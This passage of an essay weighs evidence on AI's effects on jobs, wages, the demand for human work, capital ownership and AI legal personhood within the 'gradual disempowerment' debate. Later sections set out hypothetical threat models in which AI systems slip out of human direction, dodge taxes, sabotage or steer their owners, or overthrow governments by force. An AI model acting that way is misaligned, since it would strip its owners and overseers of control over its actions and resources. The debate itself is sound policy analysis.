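Even if people keep this work, it may not employ many of them. Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of about 35 did then. As Furman (2026) explains in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, the people who remained would spend much of their time in meetings, testing ideas on other economists and trying to persuade officials. Furman had earlier been a junior member of the council's staff, and thinks AI could do 95% of that job under the direction of senior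 economists. (The rest included finding Joseph Stiglitz a new tie after he spilled something on his old one.)

This is one person's judgment about one unusual office, and it concerns the work the council used to do. Furman says it is a separate question what such a council should do now that it has AI. The answer might include new work for economists. But the jobs AI would take are the junior ones, so Catalini and colleagues' worry about where future checkers will come from applies here too.

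### What the payrolls show

The most closely watched evidence on junior jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists, updated in August. It uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms that together employ between 3.5 and 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could affect, then compares workers of different ages.

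Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. In the three least exposed groups, employment at the same ages grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed jobs (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

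Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and base pay didn't adjust in the same way. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with the work. This fits the distinction between automation and augmentation in *New Frontiers*, although the Stanford study counts jobs and doesn't show whether any of them involve new tasks.

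Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment of young workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Critics, according to Fortune (2026), have blamed higher interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic. Some of these explanations fit the data poorly. The figure barely changes when the researchers control for how sensitive occupations are to interest rates, and the broader pattern remains when they exclude technology firms.

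Education is a more serious problem for the AI explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the share of workers in each occupation with a college degree, the gap halves to about 9 points. Adding controls for interest rates and remote work brings it to 8 points, which chance could plausibly explain. AI might still be the cause. It is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education could remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. But the data would look similar if demand for young graduates had fallen for some other reason. Exposed and unexposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not shown that AI caused the gap.

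They also find no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Earlier studies by Chandar, by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, and by Gimbel and colleagues likewise found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion from unemployment figures. Fortune reported in July 2026 that he had found unemployment had not risen more among workers in highly exposed jobs than among other workers. US unemployment in June was 4.2%, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Anthropic's measure of exposure has the advantage of including what people actually do with AI. It rates a job as more exposed if AI could in theory do its tasks, people already use Claude for them at work, and a larger share of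 that use is automated.

McCrory's result and the Stanford result can both be right. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the Stanford sample, so even a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. Graduates who have never had a job also wouldn't be counted as unemployed workers from exposed occupations, because they have no previous occupation.

The labor share looks worse for the skeptics. It was 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. But it has been falling for decades, and GDN Online lists weaker unions and manufacturing moving abroad among the causes. The record low is consistent with displacement exceeding reinstatement over a long period, though it is weak evidence of what AI has done since 2022.

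### Three scenarios for 2030

In a paper the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, Korinek and colleagues work out what would follow from different assumptions about AI, including how many new tasks it creates. They divide workers into a cognitive group, who do management, professional, sales and office work, and everyone else. In the scenarios, AI takes over some of the cognitive group's tasks, and those who lose their jobs have to look for work, often in an unfamiliar occupation. The scenarios also differ in how hard it is to find a new job.

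| Assumption or result for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: share of all tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Assumed: how much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Assumed: productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Assumed: share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Assumed: new human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
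| Result: GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Result: average wage compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Result: cognitive wage compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Result: unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Result: labor share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The labor share starts at 60% in all three scenarios. That is a conventional round figure for the US economy, so it isn't comparable with the Bureau's 53.0%. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group earn almost the same as they would have without AI, and nearly all the gain in GDP goes to the owners of capital, whose income is 81% higher. Wages for workers outside the cognitive group are 34% higher than without AI, partly because the model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics.

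Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and McCrory, a co-author, stresses in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that none of them is predetermined.

Roughly two-thirds of the fall in the labor share to 45% comes from assuming that AI creates no new tasks for people. If the extreme scenario instead had one new task for every two automated, as the modest scenario does, and everything else stayed the same, the model's equations would give a labor share of about 55%. This calculation leaves out unemployment, which changes the original result by less than a percentage point.

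Skeptics could reasonably object that a ratio of zero is too pessimistic, since the actual ratio was about a half even in the weak decades after 1987. Proponents could reply that the model assumes people keep every new task. If AI learned those tasks within a year or two, the effective ratio would drop back toward zero.

The data for 2026 can't settle this disagreement, because all three scenarios start from the same estimates of AI use in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. We would expect low unemployment today whether AI's effects will stay small or the extreme scenario is just beginning.

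## Will people go on paying for work because a human does it?

Some skeptics expect much human work to keep its value even if AI can do it better, because customers want a person to do it. Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, calls such goods "human-intrinsic" in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He writes that employing human performers is part of what it means to put on a concert. A concert played by robots is a different good, even if they play every note just as well, so better robots don't remove the demand for people.

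Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, develops the idea in an essay, *What will be scarce?*. He begins with Starbucks, which decided that automating more of its work had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store, even though coffee is easy to mechanize. Imas expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, goods and services whose value depends partly on a person being involved. He includes teaching, care, therapy and hospitality as well as art, and says that these sectors employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

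That figure doesn't show how many of those people do work that customers would pay extra to have a human do. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas suggests counting a doctor's job as relational if patients would pay more for a human to deliver the diagnosis and offer support, even if AI did everything else. He adds that nobody has the data to say which jobs are relational in this sense.

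### Four reasons to prefer a person

Buyers of original art pay partly for authenticity and status, because the picture connects them to a particular artist and other people can't have it. In care and friendship, people want someone's attention and concern, and many doubt that a machine has any to give.

Trust is a more practical reason to pay a human, since the customer wants somebody to answer for the result. A company may pay a lawyer partly so that a licensed person is accountable for the advice. This reason could weaken if insurers became willing to cover an AI system's mistakes.

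Jobs in sport and live performance look safest, because people watch them for the human effort. Computers have long played better chess than any grandmaster, yet Trammell notes that people still spend more to watch humans play than to watch computers. But he calculates that arts, entertainment and recreation together make up only 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector less than 0.6%. If most workers are to make a living from work that people pay for because a human does it, much of that work will have to be in care, teaching and hospitality.

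### What people say and what they pay

Researchers usually test for this preference by showing people the same work under different labels. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on creative writing with about 27,000 people. Readers rated identical text 6.2% lower on average when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including presenting the work as a collaboration.

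Those experiments ended in June 2024, and later results are mixed. *The human-authorship halo* (Haverals, 2025) found a 13.7-percentage-point bias toward writing labeled as human, compared with 34.3 points among AI judges. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found that labels had no reliable effect on how much readers enjoyed short stories, although readers thought the "human" ones had taken far longer to write. *Where does the bias begin?* found that an AI label lowered average liking for visual art from 5.29 to 5.03, and that the gap shrank when viewers had cues for interpreting the picture.

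*Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 results from 76,142 people, covers consumers' responses to AI more generally. On average, consumers were about a fifth of a standard deviation less favorable to AI. This aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years. It was strongest toward robots, which gives some reason to expect that people will keep paying for human nurses and childcare workers.

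Ratings are also a poor guide to spending. In the survey reported in *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay anything. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), which used real money, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people part of a short story by AI and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew the truth judged the story more harshly, but both groups were willing to give up about the same amount of their pay, and do about the same amount of dull transcription work, to read the ending. Yet 40% of participants said they would pay less for a story by AI, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

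Conlon and Schwardmann's *Creative destruction* (2026) tested the preference in a small market with 1,025 participants. Amateurs and creative professionals designed simple computer games by giving instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI also designed games on its own, with one attempt at each and no chance to test them. Consumers then bid up to a dollar of real money to play a game for at least a minute instead of a plain version of it.

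In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. The professionals' games, which a separate group of consumers valued, also fetched less than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's advantage was 6.8 cents when consumers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did. That difference could easily be due to chance, so telling consumers who had designed a game didn't measurably narrow the gap.

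This is strong evidence about cheap, anonymous products but weaker evidence about the relational sector, because AI wrote the code for every game and consumers never met the designers. Conlon and Schwardmann expect their results to apply to many mid-level creative jobs, but less clearly to superstar markets such as music and books.

Imas found a stronger preference when ownership was exclusive. He and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy, instead of one of many, raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. (In the interview with Patel, he describes a version with real payments in which exclusivity made no difference to the AI prints.)

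But people will also pay for exclusivity that doesn't come from human work. In another experiment, by Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. Sellers of machine-made goods can limit editions too. In 2025 Christie's sold a collection of AI-generated art for more than $700,000, beating its estimates, according to Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

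There is less evidence about advice and companionship. Conlon and Schwardmann cite earlier work in which people making real choices favored an algorithm's recommendations, which suggests that human advisers can't count on a general preference for humans.

### When nobody can tell

A preference for human work doesn't help workers much if buyers can't tell which work is human. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analyzed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to identify the human-made pictures in a set of 50, of which AI had made 26. The median score was 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

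People thought their own favorite picture was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures 54.6% of the time. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% of favorites were by AI. In every opinion group, at least a third of respondents chose as their favorite an AI picture that they believed was by a person. The participants were readers of one blog, but *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments*, a blind-listening experiment on music, found the same link between liking a piece and believing it was human-made.

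Neither study can show whether believing that a human made a work causes people to like it, or the reverse. Either way, sellers who hide their use of AI can collect the premium that buyers mean to pay for human work. Human artists would need a reliable way to prove they made their work. Teachers and waiters don't have this problem, at least until robots look convincingly human.

### How cheap machines could enlarge the human sector

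If buyers really do prefer work done by humans and can act on that preference, it could matter more as machines improve. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, compared with less than 2% now. Food became cheaper, but people could eat only so much, so they spent more of their income on manufactured goods and then on services. Imas cites an estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of such shifts between sectors, and changes in relative prices for the rest.

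He expects AI to have a similar effect. If it makes most goods cheap, people will have more to spend on the things they want more of as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio is larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that the labor share may fall, but doesn't expect it to reach zero. He also says his account works best for rich countries. Poorer countries that make commodities for export may lose that income and have too few wealthy customers at home for services provided by people.

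Trammell shows how far this could go with a simple formula for a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Let K be the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human-made goods. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human goods only 1, so this consumer values machine goods much more. But each additional machine good adds less satisfaction than the one before. Prices are proportional to the satisfaction one more unit adds, which is 10e^(−K) for machine goods and e^(−L) for human goods. If L stays at 1, human goods make up 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10.

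Trammell nevertheless thinks the labor share will probably fall toward zero, because the formula leaves out the new things that machines could make. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000, not foreseeing cars and smartphones, might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend the rest of their money on singers. In a later version of the formula, the satisfaction from machine goods is N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where N rises as people or AI invent new products. If K and N both grow from 10 to 100, the human share falls from 9% to 1%.

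People's limited time is another obstacle to demand for human work. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even if it were free, and going to a play leaves less time for whatever entertainment AI has invented. The rich may also compete for status through what they own rather than through the human services they buy. If the people who invest most and spend least on human services accumulate most of the wealth, their tastes will have a growing influence on demand.

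Imas replies that factories displaced artisans when most households were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. He thinks demand for the human element can return once the basics are cheap enough. In a comment on the essay, Trammell points out that the rich have spent relatively more on human services since the Dark Ages. Yet societies are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on human performers.

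Trammell's argument about performers is the stronger one. Health care and education are harder to judge. Spending on them has grown, as Imas's theory predicts, but machines couldn't do most of the work, so we can't tell how much people were paying to have a human do it and how much they were paying for work that only a human could do.

Competition from AI can lower human wages even when clients prefer a human. Suppose a client values an hour with a human therapist at $100 and an hour with an AI therapist at $70, and the AI charges $2. The AI gives her $68 of value beyond its price, so she will pay the human no more than $32. If human therapists can charge $100 today, that may be because there is no good $2 alternative.

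### Tastes can change

In the interview with Patel, Imas says an important question is whether people will come to see AI therapists as simply better. He offers an evolutionary reason to doubt that they will, since people who prefer human company are more likely to find a partner and have children. But tastes could change within one generation, much faster than evolution works.

AI toys and chatbots are already pervasive in children's bedrooms, classrooms and daycares, but data on their effects are scarce, according to Shah and Murphy-Reuter's *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (2026). Axios' *Human attention is childhood's next digital divide* (2026) mentions research showing that young children are especially likely to trust chatbots and to think of them as human. These children may still not want AI nurses when they are 80. Familiarity with AI can also make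 people disapprove of it. Scientific American reports that people who understand how AI art is made find it less ethical.

### Income, dignity and leverage

Suppose the economy grows to ten times its present size and 10% of spending goes to human services. If all that money reached workers, their total pay would equal today's entire economy, well above the roughly 60% of it that they earn now. If only half became wages, as in the arts and entertainment sector today, workers would together earn slightly less than they do now. A few stars might also take much of that pay.

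The other nine tenths of production would run without people. Patel points out that the human economy isn't a closed loop, because people buy from machines but machines don't buy coffee from human baristas. In this example, if workers receive $10 of every $100 of income and everyone spends a tenth of their income on human services, workers spend only $1 on one another's services. The other $9 of their income has to come from people who live on income from capital. If most people own some capital, this need not be a problem. Otherwise, most workers would depend on what the rich choose to buy, much as servants once did.

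They might still prefer that to living on government payments. Imas worries that people who depended on a state check would be at the mercy of whoever held power. A worker with many customers can at least lose one without losing all their income.

Human services could also provide some dignity. About 81% of the designers in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment were at least moderately proud of their games, but their pride fell slightly after they watched the AI design one, even though their own later games improved. Pride may survive better in work that customers value because a person does it, though that work has its own indignities. In *At least you're likable*, Willemyns compares a world where people earn a living by being liked to "Nosedive," a television drama in which everyone chases the same social ranking. Willemyns adds that a society that values human presence might have many rankings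 instead of one.

Workers' leverage is the least secure. If they went on strike, customers would notice, but the economy would carry on without them, as with Restrepo's supplementary workers. Nurses can put great pressure on a government today because patients need treatment. If AI could treat the patients, a strike would deprive them mainly of human company, which would be a real loss but much easier for a government to withstand.

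Some roles would still carry power because people want a human to make the decision. In Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Seth Benzell gives the example of pidyon haben, a Jewish ceremony in which parents pay five silver coins to a kohen, a member of the priestly family, to redeem a firstborn son. Andrey Fradkin suggests that a virtual kohen could collect the money, and Benzell replies that a human rabbi would decide whether that counts. Judges and jurors also have this kind of power, but Trammell told Patel that he expects such roles to be transitional, because AI-run political systems will probably outcompete others once they are much more efficient.

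## If wages fall, does owning capital keep people in control?

Restrepo and Trammell both expect the labor share to fall toward zero in the long run, which would leave nearly all income to the owners of capital. A skeptic can accept this and still reject premise 5 of the gradual disempowerment argument, that formal controls such as ownership won't make up for lost leverage. Even if machines make everything, the people who own them can still decide what gets made.

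### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is a return on capital and so goes to human owners.

Suppose instead that AI systems do earn wages and can keep them. Anyone with enough compute can run another copy, so the copies would undercut one another until their pay barely covered their compute, leaving them nothing to save. If they still earned more than that, Davidson thinks governments could easily tax the income at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

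A commenter objects that the same logic implies companies never grow, when in fact some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage from their size. Davidson accepts that AI pay wouldn't exactly equal cost, but expects it to be close. He is more interested in the suggestion that AI systems could blur the line between their own consumption and business spending, which would let them avoid the tax and shift the economy toward what they want.

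Owners wouldn't need to understand this economy, because AI could invest for them. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would transfer ownership to AI. An owner who tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it, should do as well as an AI investing its own money.

All this assumes that the AI doesn't sabotage its owner. Davidson also expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital, and economic power to become much more concentrated. So he is claiming only that some people will stay in control, which is much weaker than claiming that people in general will.

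### Who owns the capital

Stock ownership is probably the best guide to who would gain from automation, since companies own most of the equipment that AI will make more productive. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) gives figures for the United States.

| US households, by wealth | Share of publicly traded stock, 2023 | Average holding, compared with the national average |
|---|---|---|
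| Richest 1% | 54% | 54 times |
| Next 9% | 39% | 4.3 times |
| Next 40% | 6% | 0.15 times |
| Poorest 50% | 1% | 0.02 times |

An average household in the top 1% therefore holds about 2,700 times as much stock as one in the bottom half. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no stock. About a quarter have no wealth or owe more than they own.

Real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up roughly half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house is almost uniquely ill-suited to profit from automation, because it doesn't help anyone make chips, robots or energy, and because its value comes mainly from the building and from being near other people, not from the land: the price of a median US house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

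Davidson replies that even staying alive indefinitely will probably be very cheap for someone with decent savings today. This may be true, but it doesn't help the 42%. For them, he suggests that the state tax AI, give everyone some of the money, and require them by law to invest it and spend only the returns. People would then have an income from capital without needing a new grant every year.

If the government took a fifth of all publicly traded stock and divided it equally among households, the bottom half's share would rise from 1% to about 11%. But this would require legislation, and the people who need it most would be asking for it when they could no longer gain leverage by withholding their labor.

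### Can everyone buy into the new economy?

Another way to spread the gains is for people to buy index funds, which hold shares in every company on a given list. The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that this won't work well in a technological revolution. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Although factories and railways needed a lot of investment, the aristocrats were a minor force at best within 100 to 200 years.

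Millidge thinks they owned the wrong things. Their wealth was in farmland, while most of the growth was in new kinds of capital, and new companies captured much of it. An index of established companies would miss a similar shift today. Fast-growing companies may not even need outside money. Many industrialists started with a small loan for one factory and built an empire out of the profits, and some internet founders did much the same. (This seems less likely to happen with data centers, whose builders need enormous sums and often have to give investors a share in return.)

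The most promising AI companies may also be closed to ordinary savers. At the end of 2025, Trammell and Patel noted that the sultan of Oman could invest directly in xAI, but Americans couldn't do so through an ordinary retirement account. They report that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital had risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A company whose value lies in secret technology is hard for outsiders to assess, so small investors offer less for its shares than large investors who can investigate it. Ordinary savers still get some exposure when a public company such as Microsoft owns part of a private one such as OpenAI.

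Davidson answers that his argument doesn't depend on index funds, because people could have AI systems invest for them, much as venture capitalists do for their clients today. He thinks this would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned. A commenter defending the paper points out that even a brilliant adviser can't help if the law bars you from buying the shares. Another commenter replies that the same law would restrict AI systems at least as strictly, so wealth would concentrate among well-placed people rather than machines. That seems right, but most people would still have reason to worry, since the wealth would go to an elite.

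Giving everyone good AI investment advice wouldn't make wealth more equal. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism* summarizes an argument that it would freeze the distribution. If everyone's AI earns the same return, everyone's capital grows at the same rate, and nobody can catch up by working hard or starting a company.

Trammell and Patel think the wealth gap would widen. Suppose everyone earns 20% a year on their capital. A household with $100,000 makes $20,000, spends it all and never gets richer. A household with $10 million makes $2 million, spends $200,000 and doubles its wealth about every four years. The rich can also earn higher returns, because they can invest in private companies and spread the cost of advice over a larger fortune.

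In the past, this process corrected itself because when the rich built more factories, each one needed workers, so wages rose and the return on capital fell. Robots that can staff the factories remove that correction. The United States has a Gini coefficient of 0.42 for income, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has all of it. Trammell and Patel suggest that full automation could push it to around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest figure on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

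### What economists said about taxing capital

Trammell and Patel conclude that only a steep, progressive and worldwide tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Albrecht (2026) disagrees with both halves of their essay.

Albrecht doubts that the labor share will reach zero. For that to happen while workers still earn something, capital has to keep accumulating forever. But savers want perhaps 3% a year for waiting, and they also need to recover what their machines lose in value. If better models make AI chips lose 30% a year, a new chip has to earn about 33% a year to be worth buying, no matter how many already exist. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70% or 80%. Trammell, writing for Forethought, maintains that the labor share goes toward zero in every canonical model with advanced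 enough automation. Albrecht may still be right that it would stay above zero for a long time. But even if capital's share is only 70%, most income goes to owners, so it matters who they are.

Albrecht's objection, that the tax would lower wages, is more troubling. Suppose savers insist on 5% after tax, and the government takes half of all returns. They will now pay only for machines that earn at least 10%, so nobody builds the ones that would have earned 7%, and the workers who would have used those machines earn less. A worldwide agreement wouldn't solve this, since savers can avoid the tax by spending their money instead of investing it.

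In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz responds that this misses the point of the scenario, because workers whose labor is worthless have no wages to lose. I think both arguments can be right about different periods, which makes a heavy tax on capital difficult to time. The tax is most likely to hurt workers while they still earn wages, but it is hardest to pass after they stop earning them.

Owners can also move their money to countries with lower taxes. Suppose someone has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One raises its taxes, so she puts all her new investment into the other. At a 5% return, it takes around a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one. At a 100% return, which Trammell and Patel consider for an automated economy, it takes less than a year. Davidson's confidence that governments can easily tax AI income at 50% therefore depends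 on governments acting together.

The economist Tom Holden suggested taxing consumption instead, which needn't discourage saving. Trammell and Patel accept the point about efficiency, but reply that only redistributing capital keeps power widely spread. A consumption tax could pay for everyone to live comfortably while a few families still owned nearly everything.

Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) presents Jones's argument that if AI became as abundant as air, nobody could charge for it, and capital's share of income would fall to zero. Tyler Cowen, who posted the argument, calls it a thought experiment, not a prediction. Mowshowitz objects that any human labor that AI could perfectly replace would then be worthless too. Income would presumably go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land or energy, so shares in an AI company would be poor protection.

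### Property without wages behind it

Jan Kulveit, the lead author of the original paper, makes a more basic objection in *Post-AGI Economics as if Nothing Ever Happens* (2026). A property right often amounts to a row in a database that a state or company runs, and it has value only while the state is willing and able to enforce it. Economists can usually take that enforcement for granted, but Kulveit thinks they shouldn't when asking what a state will do once it no longer needs its people.

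Davidson says property already depends entirely on the state, and asks why this would matter more if wages fell. A commenter answers that wages limit the harm from losing property. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody could earn wages, everyone would be in the pensioner's position, and a single confiscation, fraud or bad investment could ruin a family for good. Davidson's rule against spending the principal would prevent some of these losses, but it wouldn't stop the government from taking the money.

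David Duvenaud, who also co-wrote the paper, described a scenario in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. In it, a small group of people legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but they don't produce anything or decide how it runs. They live in luxury at first, but are in danger once land or energy runs short and others start to ask why a few people should use so much of it. Duvenaud admits that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people couldn't go on collecting a small rent forever.

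That is a significant concession. States today protect many people who produce nothing, including pensioners and heirs, and keeping everyone alive would cost a rich economy very little. Mowshowitz is less hopeful, because people who respected one another's property have often taken the wealth of groups without power. He also points out that a large wealth tax is itself a mild override of property rights. The skeptic therefore needs a state that can take a good part of the owners' wealth but will leave them the rest.

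Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep some power even if nobody needs their work, because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with engineered viruses. A commenter on their essay replies that viruses threaten people much more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. Such a state would also have a reason to want fewer people around. The ability to do damage therefore looks like a poor foundation for property rights.

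### The king's revenue

Even secure property may not bring control. Proponents illustrate this with the British king. Kulveit traces the tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, back to offices that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century. Early kings had a lot of say over the duties and could spend the money, but the present king has very little say over either.

One commenter objects that kings lost their power through force and the fear of it, rather than gradually. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne after defying Parliament, and James's replacement gave up most of the remaining royal powers. The American colonies rebelled over taxes, and the French executed Louis XVI. After that, British monarchs had good reason to agree to Parliament's requests. The AI equivalent would be AI systems overthrowing some governments by force and frightening the rest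 into surrendering, which is the older AI takeover scenario.

The commenter has the stronger argument. But while a king is likely to notice when someone takes his power, other owners may not. Millidge points out that shareholders already have little control over the companies they own. Someone with an index fund owns a tiny part of hundreds of firms and has no reason to study any of them, while the managers of each firm think about it all day. Those managers didn't need to threaten shareholders to gain control. AI managers would work faster, know more and run businesses that are harder for outsiders to follow.

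Trammell and Patel expect family trusts to hold a growing share of wealth, and note that AI may make it easier to bind heirs to a fixed policy. If a trust's AI manager perfectly obeyed a dead founder's instructions, the trust would still have human beneficiaries, but no living person would direct its money.

Davidson answers that owners would have truthful AI advisers, which would warn them that they were losing control in time for them to change the AI's goals. Kulveit expects the AI systems inside a large institution to serve the institution rather than the person nominally in charge. He also doubts that owners' wishes will remain their own. He compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old, whose parents can change what she wants just by showing her new things. He thinks wealth wouldn't protect owners from this influence, because anonymous accounts run by people with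 almost no money influence what Elon Musk thinks. Davidson replies that people would also own the AI systems that produce culture, so they could still shape what those systems promote.

### How quickly could control drift away?

Suppose 1% of all capital escapes effective human direction and grows at 10% a year, while the other 99% grows at 5%. The two are equal when

1.10ᵗ = 99 × 1.05ᵗ

which happens after about 99 years. If the rates are 30% and 10%, it takes about 28 years. People needn't feel any poorer along the way. In the slower case, the capital they still direct grows to more than 120 times its original size, and in the faster case to about 14 times.

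Millidge explains how owners of capital might begin to lose their share of wealth. A landlord who rents a field to a factory owner doesn't know how much the factory will earn, so he charges too little and the factory owner keeps the difference. Investors would know even less about businesses that AI runs. If 1% of their share passes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners are left with half the wealth after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks established owners have historically kept less than half of new value, which would dilute them much faster.

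A skeptic should ask who gains the wealth that existing owners lose. The newcomers who displaced the aristocrats in the Industrial Revolution were people, so humanity's share didn't fall. Trammell and Patel expect even this turnover to stop, because people will own AI entrepreneurs as capital and leave them to their heirs. Millidge expects independent AI systems to keep the wealth that passes to them. The two essays predict nearly opposite futures, and much of the difference depends on whether AI systems can hold wealth, in law or in practice.

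The skeptic would also reject the gap in growth rates. If some investments return 10%, human owners can tell their AI systems to buy them. One LessWrong reader makes this point against Millidge's analogy, arguing that if people can make AI loyal without making it less competitive, they are like aristocrats who had their own share of industrialists and workers devoted to enriching them. With equal growth rates, the escaped 1% would stay at 1%. Taxes could have the same effect. In the slower example, an annual tax of about 4.5% on the escaped capital would keep its share from growing, if somebody could identify that capital and collect the tax.

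Proponents have a good reply about growth rates, which is that Davidson's owner keeps up with the fastest investors by never checking on her AI, so her capital may come to resemble the capital that has escaped. The difference is whether she can still take her money back and spend it as she likes, in which case she has only delegated a job. If her AI is somewhat misaligned, she may not find out whether she can until she tries. Davidson sketches a future in which people can compete only by using AI systems that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. He finds it coherent but unlikely, partly because millions of AI researchers could be working on the misalignment in the meantime.

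## Can the law keep a responsible human behind every AI system?

Wealth can gradually move from people to AI systems only if AI systems can own it. The law currently treats an AI system as property, and some skeptics want to keep it that way. If an AI can't own anything, make contracts for itself, hold office or be sued, then its human principal must own what it earns, honor its deals and pay for the harm it does. The principal is the person or human-run body that the AI acts for and that is legally responsible for it.

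The principal keeps the power, because she can legally sell the system or switch it off. She also has a reason to watch it, because she pays for its mistakes. If this works, it would seriously weaken premise 5 of the gradual disempowerment argument, that formal controls won't make up for lost leverage. It would also ease the competitive pressure in premise 3, since a company gains nothing by delegating to a system that costs more in damages than it saves in wages.

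### How a company can be a person

A legal person is anything that can have legal rights and duties. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, calls this the orthodox theory and notes that corporations, cities and ships already qualify. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, trace the idea to a 1250 commentary by Pope Innocent IV, usually credited with the notion that a monastery could hold rights as a *persona ficta*, or fictional person.

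The law treats a company as a legal person, so it can own a warehouse, sign a lease and be a defendant. If it goes bankrupt, limited liability means its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. An AI system has no such legal status. If a retailer's purchasing software orders 10,000 chairs, the retailer generally owes the money.

### Laws that deny AI personhood

Idaho passed the first ban on AI personhood in 2022. Under *Personhood Status*, in the Idaho Statutes, AI "shall not be granted personhood," and neither shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements." Companies that the state already recognized keep their status. According to Liebman, the bill's sponsor also warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, a tree that owned itself and brothels staffed by robots.

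Utah followed with *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), which forbids governmental entities from granting or recognizing legal personhood for AI, as well as for plants, weather and astronomical objects. Neither law specifies who owns what an AI earns or who pays when it causes harm.

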